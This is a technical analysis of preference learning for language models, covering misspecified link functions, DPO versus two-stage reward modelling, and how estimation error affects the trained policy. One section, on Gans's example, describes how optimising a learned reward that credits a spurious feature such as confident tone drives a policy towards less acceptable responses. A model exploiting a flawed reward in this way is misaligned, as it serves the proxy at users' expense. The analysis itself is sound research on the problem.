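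To test the methods, Kallus simulated choices among ten actions with 1,000 comparisons per data set and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The true link was an even mixture of two logistic curves, shifted by s in opposite directions. At s = 0 this is a single logistic curve, but at s = 1.5 it has a plateau around zero. The mixture formula then gives a preference probability of only 0.56 for a gap of 1, and 0.94 for a gap of 2.

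All methods did well at s = 0. DPO, which assumes the logistic link, got worse as s grew. Profiling's reward barely changed but was lower than that of orthogonalisation, which was best throughout. Ranking also got worse, because the version Kallus ran replaces the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth logistic loss, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover.

In a second experiment, Kallus fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts. DPO again did worse as the link became less logistic. This time, ranking was the most stable of the three alternatives. Kallus ran only four replications and advises reading the result qualitatively.

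### What an unknown link costs in variance

Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, estimate a score for each item with an explicit formula, without assuming a link function. Their method needs a continuous covariate that shifts the choice in a known direction and varies widely enough to outweigh everything else that affects it. In their basketball example, this covariate is the difference between two teams' recent winning percentages. Comparisons between texts seldom include such a covariate.

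Let x be this covariate, with its coefficient set to 1, and let v be the score difference minus the random noise, leaving out other covariates. Item i beats item j when x + v > 0. Suppose we guess that i wins whenever x > 0. For positive v, this guess is wrong only if x lies between −v and 0, an interval of length v. Dividing the difference between the actual result and the guess by the probability density of x weights every part of the interval equally, so the average is v. Averaging over the noise, which has mean zero, leaves the score difference. Least squares on these transformed results then gives the scores.

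Song and colleagues simulated 101 items, with one comparison per pair, and compared their method with a Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. The table gives the largest bias in absolute value among the three item scores they report for each kind of noise:

| Noise in the simulated choices | Unspecified link | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.008 | 0.167 |
| Logistic, standard deviation 1 | 0.016 | 0.206 |
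| Mixture of two normals | 0.012 | 0.216 |
| Standard logistic (Bradley–Terry is right) | 0.070 | 0.012 |

In the second row, Bradley–Terry fails because its scale is wrong, not because its link has the wrong shape. The noise is logistic but less spread out than the standard kind, and Song and colleagues fix the coefficient of x at 1 in Bradley–Terry too. With a free coefficient, Bradley–Terry would be correctly specified. In the last row their own method has the larger bias, probably because x no longer varies more than the noise (the standard deviation is 1.17 for x and 1.81 for the noise).

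They also find that Bradley–Terry estimates the effects of the other covariates without bias under every kind of noise. They suggest that the large sample is the reason, but more data does not remove a misspecification bias. The simulation's design is a better explanation. The other covariates affect the choice directly with weights −0.5 and 0.5, and they affect x with weights 0.5 and −0.5. These influences cancel, so the covariates have no net effect on the choices, and a model with any symmetric link would estimate their weights correctly.

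MSE is the sum of squared bias and variance, so a method with lower bias can still have a higher MSE. With normal noise, the scores from the unspecified-link method have a standard deviation of about 0.28, which contributes 0.076 to the MSE. The squared bias of Bradley–Terry is at most 0.028. Song and colleagues don't report the Bradley–Terry standard deviations, so it is unclear from the simulation which method has the lower MSE with one comparison per pair. With three comparisons per pair, the variance of the unspecified-link method falls to about 0.025. If the Bradley–Terry bias stays the same, then for the item where it is largest, its square alone exceeds the entire MSE of the unspecified-link method.

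### Dropping the reward model or the reward

The opposite choice is to trust the link and drop the reward model. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, slightly perturb a policy's parameters and sample N pairs of outputs, each with one output from the original policy and one from the perturbed policy. They ask M people which output in each pair they prefer, convert each vote share into a reward gap with the inverse of the link, and average the gaps. The average estimates how much the perturbation changes the expected reward, and so which way to move the parameters.

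The method assumes no parametric reward, so it can't misspecify one, but it needs repeated labels on each pair. With M votes on each of N pairs, its error bound includes a term of order √(log M/M) that more pairs do not reduce. The inverse link is curved, so converting a noisy vote share to a reward gap introduces bias. With 100 votes on a pair whose true gap is 2, the estimated gap is too large by 0.036 on average, and averaging over many such pairs doesn't remove that error. A wrong link would cause a larger error. If 10% of votes were flipped and the link ignored this, the estimated gap would approach 1.416 instead of 2, however large M and N were.

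If no reward exists, the preference model itself has to change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a vector of 2k numbers instead of a single score. In the smallest version, k = 1, response i has the vector (uᵢ, vᵢ), and the log-odds that i beats j are

uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If every vᵢ equals 1, the expression becomes uᵢ − uⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward u. Larger versions add k such terms and, with enough terms, can reproduce every possible table of log-odds for any finite set of responses.

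The smallest version can fit Case 3 exactly, with the vectors for a, b and c placed 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1.265. The log-odds between neighbours are then the squared radius times sin 120°, or 1.386, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.8. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences that they built, where Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing.

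The variance depends on the number of responses. In Case 3 we can measure the error of a preference probability but not of a reward gap. Fitted rewards give an MSE of about 0.09 + 0.5/n, where 0.09 is the squared fit error. Estimating each pair's probability separately gives 0.48/n, so the more flexible model has a lower MSE at every sample size for which the formulas hold.

With eleven responses, the flexible model needs more data. Suppose the responses are arranged in a circle and each beats the next five with probability 0.8. A reward model has ten free score differences and an MSE of about 0.09 + 2.5/n. A table of all 55 probabilities has an MSE of about 8.8/n, which is lower only beyond roughly 70 comparisons. The two-number model is between them, with 19 free parameters, because three of its 22 numbers can change without affecting any log-odds. Whether its lower variance than the table's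 outweighs its bias depends on how closely two numbers per response can describe the preferences.

Computation is less of an obstacle. A network that reads two responses together has to process each of the 55 pairs, whereas the vector model processes each response once, as a reward model does. But the vector model does not give each response a single score for a policy to maximise, so the training objective has to change as well.

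### The bias that shrinks with more data

Even around θ̄, the estimate has a bias of order 1/n. The straight-line approximation behind the sandwich formula misses it, so we need the next term. For a model with one weight, write w = p̄(1 − p̄) for the curvature factor of a pair. A second-order expansion gives

E[θ̂] − θ̄ ≈ −(1/n) · { E[w(p* − p̄)Δ³]/A² + B · E[w(1 − 2p̄)Δ³]/(2A³) }.

The second term in the braces appears because the loss is not a parabola, and it is present even when the model is right. In Case 2, where the fit error is zero, it makes the average estimate exceed 1.416 by 1.94/n.

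The first term in the braces is the correlation between a comparison's gradient and its curvature. It contains the fit error and is zero when the model is right. The curvature wΔ² doesn't depend on the label, so the gradient can correlate with it only if some kinds of pair consistently pull the estimate in one direction, which requires fit errors.

For example, suppose the only feature is the number of examples in an answer. People prefer one example to none with probability 0.8, but three to none with probability only 0.4. If the two comparisons are equally common, their pulls on θ at θ = 0 are 0.3 × 1 and −0.1 × 3, which cancel, so θ̄ = 0. The pairs that pull θ down have nine times the curvature of the pairs that pull it up.

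A sample in which 60% of the pairs pull the estimate up therefore has less curvature to limit the movement, and its noise-free fit is 0.057. If 60% pull it down, the fit moves only to −0.041. The two shifts don't cancel, so the average estimate over all samples is 0.19/n above θ̄. At n = 100 this bias is only 0.002, compared with a standard error of 0.089.

Ye and colleagues use an expansion of this kind in an extension of their theory, but they replace the curvature with its average, which removes the correlation term. They conclude that an estimator with lower variance also has a smaller order-1/n bias. That doesn't follow when the model is wrong, because the missing term depends on more than the variance.

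Leaving out the 1/n bias hardly changes the MSE around θ̄, since the square of that bias is of order 1/n². It changes the MSE around the true reward more, because squaring the total bias produces a cross term between the 1/n bias and the lasting one. In Case 2 the cross term is 2 × (−0.584) × 1.94/n, or −2.27/n, so the MSE of plain maximum likelihood is closer to 0.342 + 4.1/n than to 0.342 + 6.36/n. Adding half a vote to each side removes the 1/n bias and restores the 6.36. Because the cross term is of the same order as the variance, a method that lowers the variance of a misspecified estimate may not lower its MSE around the true reward.

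## How much worse does the resulting policy become?

Mean squared error treats errors of the same size as equally serious, whichever weight they affect. But an error in the reward makes the policy worse only if it changes which responses the policy favours, so a small error can do more harm than a large one. The suboptimality gap directly measures how much worse the policy becomes.

### A floor and a variance term

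Fix a rule for turning a reward into a policy, such as the penalised objective with a given β. Every θ then has its own policy π_θ. Let J(θ) be the expected true reward of that policy, J* the expected true reward of the best policy, and R(θ) = J* − J(θ) the gap. For large n the estimate θ̂ lies close to the best-fitting parameter θ̄, so we can expand the gap around θ̄:

R(θ̂) ≈ R(θ̄) − ∇J(θ̄)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ̄) + ½(θ̂ − θ̄)ᵀC(θ̂ − θ̄), with C = −∇²J(θ̄).

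Ye and colleagues assume that θ̄ also gives the highest expected reward of any parameter in the model. The slope ∇J(θ̄) is then zero and the middle term disappears. Averaging the last term over repeated data sets turns the products of errors into variances and covariances, which leaves

E[R(θ̂)] ≈ R(θ̄) + ½ trace(C · Var(θ̂)).

This is their Theorem 6.3, except that the printed statement omits the ½ that appears in its proof. The omission doesn't affect which of two estimators has the smaller gap, but it doubles the predicted effect of variance on the gap.

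More comparisons cannot lower R(θ̄), but they shrink the variance term in proportion to 1/n. The omitted terms are of order d^(3/2)/(n^(3/2)λ³), where d is the number of weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A. If strong preferences make λ ten times smaller, n must be 100 times larger to keep this bound the same.

Case 1 has responses of length 0, 1 and 2 with true rewards 0, 2 and 0, and a fitted reward of θ × length. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, π_θ chooses the three lengths with probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), so

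J(θ) = 2e^θ/(1 + e^θ + e^(2θ)).

The best-fitting value is θ̄ = 0, which leaves the policy uniform, with an expected reward of 2/3. The best policy always produces the middle-length response, for a reward of 2, so the floor is 2 − 2/3 = 1.333. The curvature C is 4/9 and the variance of θ̂ is 2/n, so the variance term is ½ × 4/9 × 2/n = 0.444/n. With 100 comparisons between different responses, this term is about 0.0044, or 0.3% of the gap. Removing the fit error's share of the variance would lower the term to 0.0036.

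Part of the floor comes from the penalty and not from the wrong model. Even with the true reward, the penalised policy at β = 1 writes the middle length only 79% of the time:

| Example, with β = 1 | Gap with the true reward | Gap with the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: rewards 0, 2, 0 | 0.426 | 1.333 |
| Case 2: two responses, 10% of labels flipped | 0.238 | 0.391 |

Misspecification therefore makes the policy worse by 0.91 in Case 1 and by 0.15 in Case 2. Ye and colleagues state that the floor is zero when the model is correct. With a penalised policy, that is true only if J* means the expected reward of the policy obtained by optimising the true reward under the same penalty.

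In Case 2 the fitted gap is 1.416 instead of 2, so lowering β from 1 to 0.708 gives exactly the policy that the true reward would give at β = 1. A greedy policy, which always returns the response with the highest fitted reward, picks the better response without any correction. In Case 1 no choice of β helps, because the fitted reward is the same for every response. Only a richer reward, such as one that includes squared length, improves the policy.

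### When the best fit is not the best policy

The assumption that removed the middle term is condition B2 in the supplement to the paper. It requires the best-fitting parameter θ̄ to also be the maximiser of J (the printed condition says "minimizer", but the proof uses a maximiser). θ̄ balances the fit errors over pairs that the reference policy generates, whereas the maximiser of J depends on the true rewards of the responses that π_θ would generate. In Case 1 the two agree by symmetry, since lengths 0 and 2 are equally bad and any tilt towards one of them takes probability away from the middle length.

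Suppose instead that the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1. The balance condition becomes σ(θ̄) + σ(2θ̄) = 1.306, which gives θ̄ = 0.43. Writing x = e^θ, the expected reward is

J(θ) = (2x + x²)/(1 + x + x²),

and it peaks at x = 1 + √3, or θ = 1.01. Expected reward is 1.109 at θ̄ and 1.155 at the peak. Cross-entropy stops short of the peak because a larger θ would overstate how often the longest response beats the other two.

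At θ̄ the slope of J is 0.175, so the middle term of the expansion remains. Its average is the slope times the order-1/n bias of θ̂, with the sign reversed. The second-order formula for that bias gives 0.59/n, and the expected gap becomes

0.891 − 0.10/n + 0.42/n.

Here the bias slightly improves the policy because it pushes the estimate towards the peak. The same upward bias would make the policy worse if θ̄ were above the peak.

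The slope has a larger effect on a single training run than on the average over runs. With 100 comparisons the standard error of θ̂ is 0.149, so the policy's expected reward varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 0.175 × 0.149 = 0.026, while the average loss from sampling error is only 0.003. In Case 1, where the slope is zero, an equally large error in θ̂ reduces the expected reward far less.

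Without condition B2, the curvature can have the opposite sign. At β = 0.1, the fitted reward in this example makes the policy choose the longest response, worth 1, almost 99% of the time. Errors that lower θ̂ add more probability to the middle response than equally large errors that raise θ̂ remove. With 1,000 comparisons, sampling variance therefore raises expected reward by about 0.0014, and an estimator with less variance would have a slightly larger average gap.

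Even when both models are right, the condition fails if J counts only expected reward and the policy comes from the penalised objective. Doubling θ* makes the policy favour high-reward responses more strongly, which raises expected reward, so θ* doesn't maximise J. A greedy policy avoids this problem, but its expected reward jumps as θ changes, which violates Ye and colleagues' condition B1 that J be twice differentiable.

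One fix is to subtract the penalty β · KL from J. If the model is correct, θ* then maximises this penalised value by construction, and the floor is zero if J* also includes the penalty. If the model is wrong, subtracting the penalty only partly fixes the problem. For example, with rewards of 0, 2 and 1 and β = 1, the penalised value peaks at θ = 0.33, whereas the best-fitting θ is 0.43.

### What survives without the condition

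Ye and colleagues call the condition restrictive and offer a version without it, Theorem 3′. This version adds a term b to the expected gap to account for the slope times the bias. They assert that an estimator with a smaller covariance matrix has a smaller |b|. Their formula for b is linear in the covariance matrix, so b = trace(M · Var(θ̂)) for some matrix M that depends on J and the loss.

With one weight, M is a number and a smaller variance shrinks |b|, but with two or more weights a smaller covariance matrix may not. Suppose separate sets of pairs determine two weights, and each estimate has an upward bias proportional to its variance. If raising the first weight improves the policy and raising the second harms it equally, the effects of the two biases cancel and b is zero. A method that reduces only the second weight's variance also shrinks the second bias, which then no longer fully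 offsets the first, so |b| rises even though the covariance matrix is smaller.

Even a smaller |b| would not guarantee a better policy. In the example with rewards 0, 2 and 1, b is negative, so moving it towards zero increases the gap. The formula for b also omits the part of the 1/n bias that comes from the correlation between gradient and curvature.

Some of the theorem still holds despite these objections. Any two estimators that converge to θ̄ have the same floor, so replacing one with the other changes the average gap only by order 1/n. If θ̄ does maximise J, the matrix C has no negative eigenvalues, and the estimator with the smaller covariance has an average gap that is no larger, up to the omitted terms.

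A less variable estimate also makes the policy's performance more predictable, whether or not it improves the average, and this benefit doesn't depend on condition B2. To first order, the variance of the gap across data sets is ∇J(θ̄)ᵀ Var(θ̂) ∇J(θ̄), which a smaller covariance matrix can never increase.

### How a weaker penalty enlarges the variance term

The penalised policy depends on the reward only through r_θ/β, so a given error in θ̂ has ten times as large an effect on log-probabilities at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. The variance term involves the square of the error, so in Case 1 it becomes 0.444/(nβ²). If β is halved, keeping this term constant requires four times as many comparisons.

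For small β the expansion itself breaks down. The table compares it, at n = 100, with the average loss when θ̂ is normally distributed around zero with variance 0.02:

| β | Loss according to the expansion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.084 |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.209 |
| Limit as β falls to 0 | No limit | 0.667 |

In the limit the policy is greedy, so it writes the shortest response if θ̂ is negative and the longest if θ̂ is positive. Both are worth nothing, so the whole gap is 2. More comparisons don't help, because they bring θ̂ closer to zero without making it exactly zero. The best-fitting reward function gives all three responses the same reward, but a greedy policy always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, however small the difference.

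The same scaling applies when developers fit the policy directly. In practice, they choose β by balancing this sensitivity against the reward lost by staying close to π_ref, and the best value depends on the error in the reward. In the example with rewards 0, 2 and 1, expected reward is 1 for the uniform reference policy, rises to 1.155 at β = 0.42, and falls back to 1 as β approaches zero. Estimation error can't be the cause of this decline, because it occurs even with unlimited data.

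### How optimisation amplifies a wrong reward

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a general formula for this kind of decline. Let q be the probability that a response is acceptable, and suppose the learned reward is

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and s is a spurious feature. The preference data reward s, but it has no intrinsic connection to acceptability when people use the system. A confident tone could play this role. Gans also assumes that training finds the exact optimum of the penalised objective, which is

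π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(αq/β) · exp((1 − α)s/β).

The first exponential favours acceptable responses and the second favours spurious ones. Gans's Proposition 6 shows that training multiplies the weight of each acceptability level q by exp(αq/β) and by m(q), the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among the reference policy's responses at that level. If s is high mainly where q is low, the two factors have opposite effects, and lowering β strengthens both.

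In Gans's example, a reference policy writes three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. With α = 0.6 the learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest and least acceptable response has the highest reward. Gans reports the starting acceptability of 0.743 and the limit of 0.4 as β approaches zero. The formula also gives the values in between:

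| β | Share of the third response | Expected learned reward | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit as β falls to 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while acceptability rises and then falls. At β = 0.01, the genuine part of the reward divides the odds of the third response against the first by e³⁰ and the spurious part multiplies them by e³², so the net effect is to multiply the odds by e², or about 7.4.

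Acceptability is lower than before training only when β is below 0.0083. This threshold is less extreme than it looks, because the three rewards differ by at most 0.16 and so only small values of β change the policy. At β = 0.0083, the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is only 1.1.

A check on the reference policy's own responses would not have revealed the danger, because the correlation between learned reward and acceptability is 0.88 there. As 1/β increases, expected acceptability changes at a rate equal to the covariance of q and r under the current policy. Early training mostly shifts probability from the second response to the first, which raises both expected learned reward and expected acceptability. Once the second response has almost disappeared, the remaining choice is between the first and the third, and the less acceptable of these has the higher learned reward.

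Proposition 6 is an identity and doesn't imply that acceptability falls. Gans proves that if α = 1, training with any β > 0 gives expected acceptability at least as high as the reference policy's. Proposition 6 also takes s as given, so it can't be used to predict how large the spurious part will be in a real reward model.

The problem also occurs when the policy's weights stay fixed. Drawing ten samples from the reference policy and returning the one with the highest reward selects the third response 18% of the time, and expected acceptability is 0.81. With 100 samples, the third response is selected 87% of the time, and expected acceptability falls to 0.47.

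Xu and colleagues prove a bound in which a small β looks harmless. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry and the policy class contains the best policy, the gap of the two-stage route is at most a constant times

β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖r̂ − r*‖,

where v measures the complexity of the policy class and r̂ is the estimated reward. The last term does not vanish when the reward model is wrong, but nothing in the bound grows as β falls. The explanation lies in a coverage assumption, that no policy in the class makes a response more than a fixed number of times as likely as π_ref does. In Gans's example the harmful policy makes the third response up to 50 times as likely. A limit of four times would cap its share at 8%.

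Stronger optimisation can amplify the error from a wrong preference model in this way only if the error changes the ranking of responses. If each response has its own free score and flipped labels only compress the gaps between scores, as in Case 2, the fitted reward is an increasing function of the true reward. Their covariance is then non-negative under every policy, so stronger optimisation never lowers the expected true reward.

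With shared features, the ranking can change. In the earlier example where correctness is worth 3, a source 2 and politeness 1, flipped labels gave fitted weights of 1.83, 0.31 and 0.78. A correct, polite answer without a source has a true reward of 4, and a correct answer with a source but no politeness has a true reward of 5, but their fitted rewards are 2.61 and 2.14. If a policy starts out equally likely to write either answer, its expected true reward falls from 4.5 towards 4 as β decreases, even though the reward model has all the right features.

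These results describe the optimum of the training objective, which real training may reach slowly or not at all. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how training speed depends on "reward variance", the spread of the learned reward across responses the policy is likely to write. This is unrelated to the variance of θ̂. They prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the reward variance to an eighth doubles that bound.

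A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives likely responses nearly equal rewards can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate model. The analysis assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. It also implies that a policy trained for a fixed time may have a gap that comes from neither the floor nor the variance term.

### When no reward exists

In Case 3, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.8. There is no true reward, so J is undefined and the gap needs another criterion. Xu and colleagues use total preference, which is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from π_ref. They define the gap as the highest total preference within the policy class minus that of the learned policy.

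If preferences follow Bradley–Terry and the policy class contains the policy with the highest expected reward, that policy also has the highest total preference. If the class excludes that policy, expected reward and total preference can rank the remaining policies differently. Suppose π_ref always earns a reward of 0. A policy that always earns 1 wins 73.1% of comparisons with π_ref, while one that earns 0 or 3 with equal probability has a higher expected reward, 1.5, but wins only 72.6%.

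Xu and colleagues bound the gap for the policy that maximises their estimate of total preference, without assuming that a reward exists. The bound is a constant times β + √(v/n) + v/n plus the product of two errors, one in the estimated reference policy and one in the estimated preference function. When developers know π_ref exactly, the product is zero, so a wrong preference model adds nothing to the bound. The bound covers only comparisons with π_ref.

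That limitation matters in Case 3. Against a uniform reference policy, each response wins (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 50% of the time, so every policy has the same total preference and a gap of zero. If the reference policy instead produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their win rates are 56%, 44% and 50%. The best policy by this criterion then always produces a, even though people prefer c to a 80% of the time.

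A stricter criterion is how well a policy does against every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, a line of work that treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the preferred response. At the Nash equilibrium, neither can improve its win rate by changing its policy. Because the game is symmetric, no opponent beats an equilibrium policy more than half the time. If a Bradley–Terry reward exists, always giving the highest-reward response is an equilibrium, so maximising reward also meets this criterion.

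In Case 3 the equilibrium is the uniform policy, whatever π_ref is. When people compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, so with a uniform reference policy the penalised objective also gives the uniform policy. The fitted reward describes none of the three preferences correctly, but no opponent beats the resulting policy.

Estimated scores are never exactly equal, however, so a greedy policy always picks a single response, and sampling noise determines which one. Another response then beats it 80% of the time. More comparisons shrink the differences between the scores but don't change this figure, since one score is still the highest. Averaging over data sets hides the problem, because each response is equally likely to score highest and the greedy policy wins half its comparisons against any fixed opponent, but people who use a particular trained system get only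 one of those outcomes.

The penalty keeps the policy close to the equilibrium. Each fitted score difference in Case 3 has a variance of 8/n, so at β = 1 the strongest opponent wins about 53% of the time on average when n = 100 and about 50.3% when n = 10,000. The policy's disadvantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the variance term in Case 1, because the strongest opponent benefits from score errors in either direction. The disadvantage is also proportional to 1/β as long as the score differences are small compared with β.

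## Does it matter whether the reward is learned separately or inside the policy?

Developers can fit a reward model and then train a policy on it, or fit the policy directly to the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO). With unlimited data, a correct preference model and unrestricted model classes, both routes lead to the same policy. If the reward class or the policy class is too small, they can lead to different policies because they approximate in different places.

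### The identity behind DPO

Take a reward r and one prompt x. Multiply each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescale:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the DPO identity:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. Putting this expression into the penalised objective shows why π_r matters:

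expected r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the final term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_r. So π_r maximises the penalised objective, and any other policy π falls short of that maximum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The term β log Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore treats β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the reward, which we call the policy's implied reward. It puts the difference between the two responses' implied rewards through the logistic link and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss over the policy's parameters.

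### A restricted policy is a restricted reward

The identity describes the best policy among all possible policies, which a real policy class may not contain. DPO can only fit rewards that some policy in the class implies, so if the class doesn't contain the best policy, DPO can't fit the true reward.

In an inverted version of Case 1, responses of length 0, 1 and 2 have rewards 2, 0 and 2. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy class can only multiply the reference probabilities by e^(θ × length). The implied reward is then βθ × length. By symmetry, the best fit is θ = 0, so DPO leaves the policy uniform, with an expected reward of 1.33.

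A separate reward model with one free number per response learns the rewards 2, 0 and 2 exactly. Training then searches the same small class for the best policy. At β = 0.1, this policy almost always produces the shortest response, or almost always the longest. Its average reward is nearly 2, even though it can't express the true reward.

### Which route wins

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) use this construction in a systematic comparison, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, data are unlimited and training finds the exact optimum. They judge each policy by its penalised value, the expected true reward minus β · KL. In the table, a reward class is "right" if it contains r*, and a policy class is "right" if it contains the policy with the highest penalised value.

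| Reward class | Policy class | Better route | Example | Two-stage value | DPO value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Equal | Case 1, both classes unrestricted, β = 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Right | Too small | Two-stage, or equal | Case 1 upside down, β = 0.1 | 1.89 | 1.33 |
| Too small | Right | DPO, or equal | Case 1, reward proportional to length, β = 1 | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Too small | Too small | Either | Rewards 1, 0 and 1, β = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

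In the second row, the two-stage route maximises the true objective over the policy class, so DPO can't do better, because its policy belongs to the same class. In the third row, the policy class can express r* through its implied reward, so DPO recovers the best policy. The separate reward model loses information that the second stage can't restore.

When both classes are too small, a better fit does not always give a better policy. In the last row, the reward class contains a single function, which gives the two good responses 0.1 and −0.1 and the bad one 0, so it ranks the bad response above a good one. DPO's implied rewards are equal for all three responses, which fits the comparisons better but leaves the policy uniform. Optimizing the wrong reward happens to move probability away from the bad response.

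Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which the reward class is larger than the set of implied rewards and DPO still performs better. Calculated directly from their formula, DPO's advantage is about 0.000005. The order can therefore reverse, but the difference in this example is too small to matter in practice.

If the reward class and the rewards implied by the policy class are the same set, up to a constant per prompt, the two routes minimise the same loss over the same functions and return the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, in which people compare new responses from the current policy, can then do better than both. In their example, responses of length 0, 1 and 2 have rewards 12, 0 and 24, and the class limits how far the policy can favour either end. Working out the values at β = 1 gives about 15.6 for the first two routes and 20.3 for online DPO. The improvement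 comes from the new comparisons, and a separate reward model of the same class could also be refitted to them.

New comparisons don't always help. With rewards of 12, 0 and 12 and the same limit, DPO and online DPO both stay at the uniform policy, which has an expected reward of 8, while the two-stage method with the correct reward reaches 9.9. Online DPO stays at the uniform policy even with a sampling scheme designed to make the DPO loss resemble the penalised objective.

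### A bound on the loss

For either route, Shi and colleagues bound the loss in penalised value by the largest error in any reward difference:

loss ≤ max over y, y′ of | (r*(y) − r*(y′)) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) |.

In DPO, r̂ is the reward implied by the policy, while in the two-stage method it is the separately fitted reward. The bound for the two-stage method has a second term if the policy class can't express the best policy for the fitted reward.

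In Case 1 with the length-based reward, all fitted differences are zero and the largest true difference is 2, so the bound is 2, while the actual loss at β = 1 is 0.47. The bound is loose because it depends on the worst pair of responses, even if no policy is likely to produce them. Comparisons of common responses do little to limit this worst-case error.

### An earlier result that favoured DPO

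Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had reached a conclusion more favourable to DPO. They studied linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, apart from the normalising term. Let ε be the largest difference between r* and its closest linear approximation. Their bound on the two-stage suboptimality gap contains 2ε, which more data can't remove. For DPO, the corresponding term is the smaller of 2ε and a constant times

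β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*),

where π* is the best penalised policy and π_θ* is the best one in the class. Nika and colleagues suggest lowering β in proportion to 1/√n, so that this term vanishes as n grows, provided the divergence stays bounded.

The result depends on that proviso. By the decomposition above, β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) equals the penalised value lost by using π_θ* in place of π*. In Case 1, with policies that can only favour longer or shorter responses, this loss is 0.47 at β = 1 and 1.22 at β = 0.1, and it approaches 1.33 as β falls to zero. For small β, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, because π* concentrates on a response that these policies can't single out.

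Nika and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the best penalised policy. The divergence is then zero, but so is DPO's misspecification, since the policy can express r*. Their result therefore belongs in the third row of the table. Shi and colleagues added cases with too small a policy class, dropped the restriction to linear models, and compared the two routes by their shared objective, the penalised value.

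### Why the policy can have the harder task

Reward models are often smaller than policies. Shi and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI with 6 billion parameters for the reward model and 175 billion for the policy. This difference in size does not necessarily make the third row the usual case, because writing an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time is more complicated than scoring a finished one.

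Suppose the reference policy starts an answer with "Yes" or "No", each with probability one half. It cites a source half the time after "Yes" and never after "No". People value only the source, which has a reward of 2. A reward model needs only one feature, whether the answer cites a source. At β = 1, the best policy cites sources more often after "Yes" than the reference policy does, and it also starts with "Yes" 81% of the time, because only those answers can cite a source. The policy therefore has to learn a preference over first words that isn't in the reward and that depends on π_ref.

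Shi and colleagues show how this affects sample size when answers have two tokens. If only k of the first token's d features affect the reward, a reward model that uses this sparsity can estimate reward differences with an average squared error of order (k log d)/n, up to a term for the confidence level. The policy's target generally depends on all d features, so no estimator of it can have a worst-case error below order d/n.

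The practical advantage is less certain. The k log d/n rate comes from an estimator that restricts the number of non-zero weights, which takes a lot of computation. An alternative that takes less computation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, but its guarantee is of order √(k log d/n). The lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least of order d², ignoring logarithms, and for such n the alternative's guarantee is no better than d/n. The size of the advantage also depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the weights sufficed. With d = 4,096, k log d is then between 35% and 62% of d, ignoring constants.

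### Experiments with weakened models

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. A published harmlessness model served as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its output layer and last block, and the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. Each run used 10,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for evaluation, and they ran each experiment with three random seeds.

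The two-stage route did better than online DPO with a weak policy and the true reward. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the policy was full. It also did better when both were weak, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

These results agree with the theory, but the setup stayed close to its assumptions. The "strong" reward model was the true reward, so it contained no estimation error. The second stage used a regression on reward differences instead of the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

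Another experiment varied the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 9,000. As the number fell, the separate reward model outperformed a DPO policy's implied reward on labels for both safety and overall quality.

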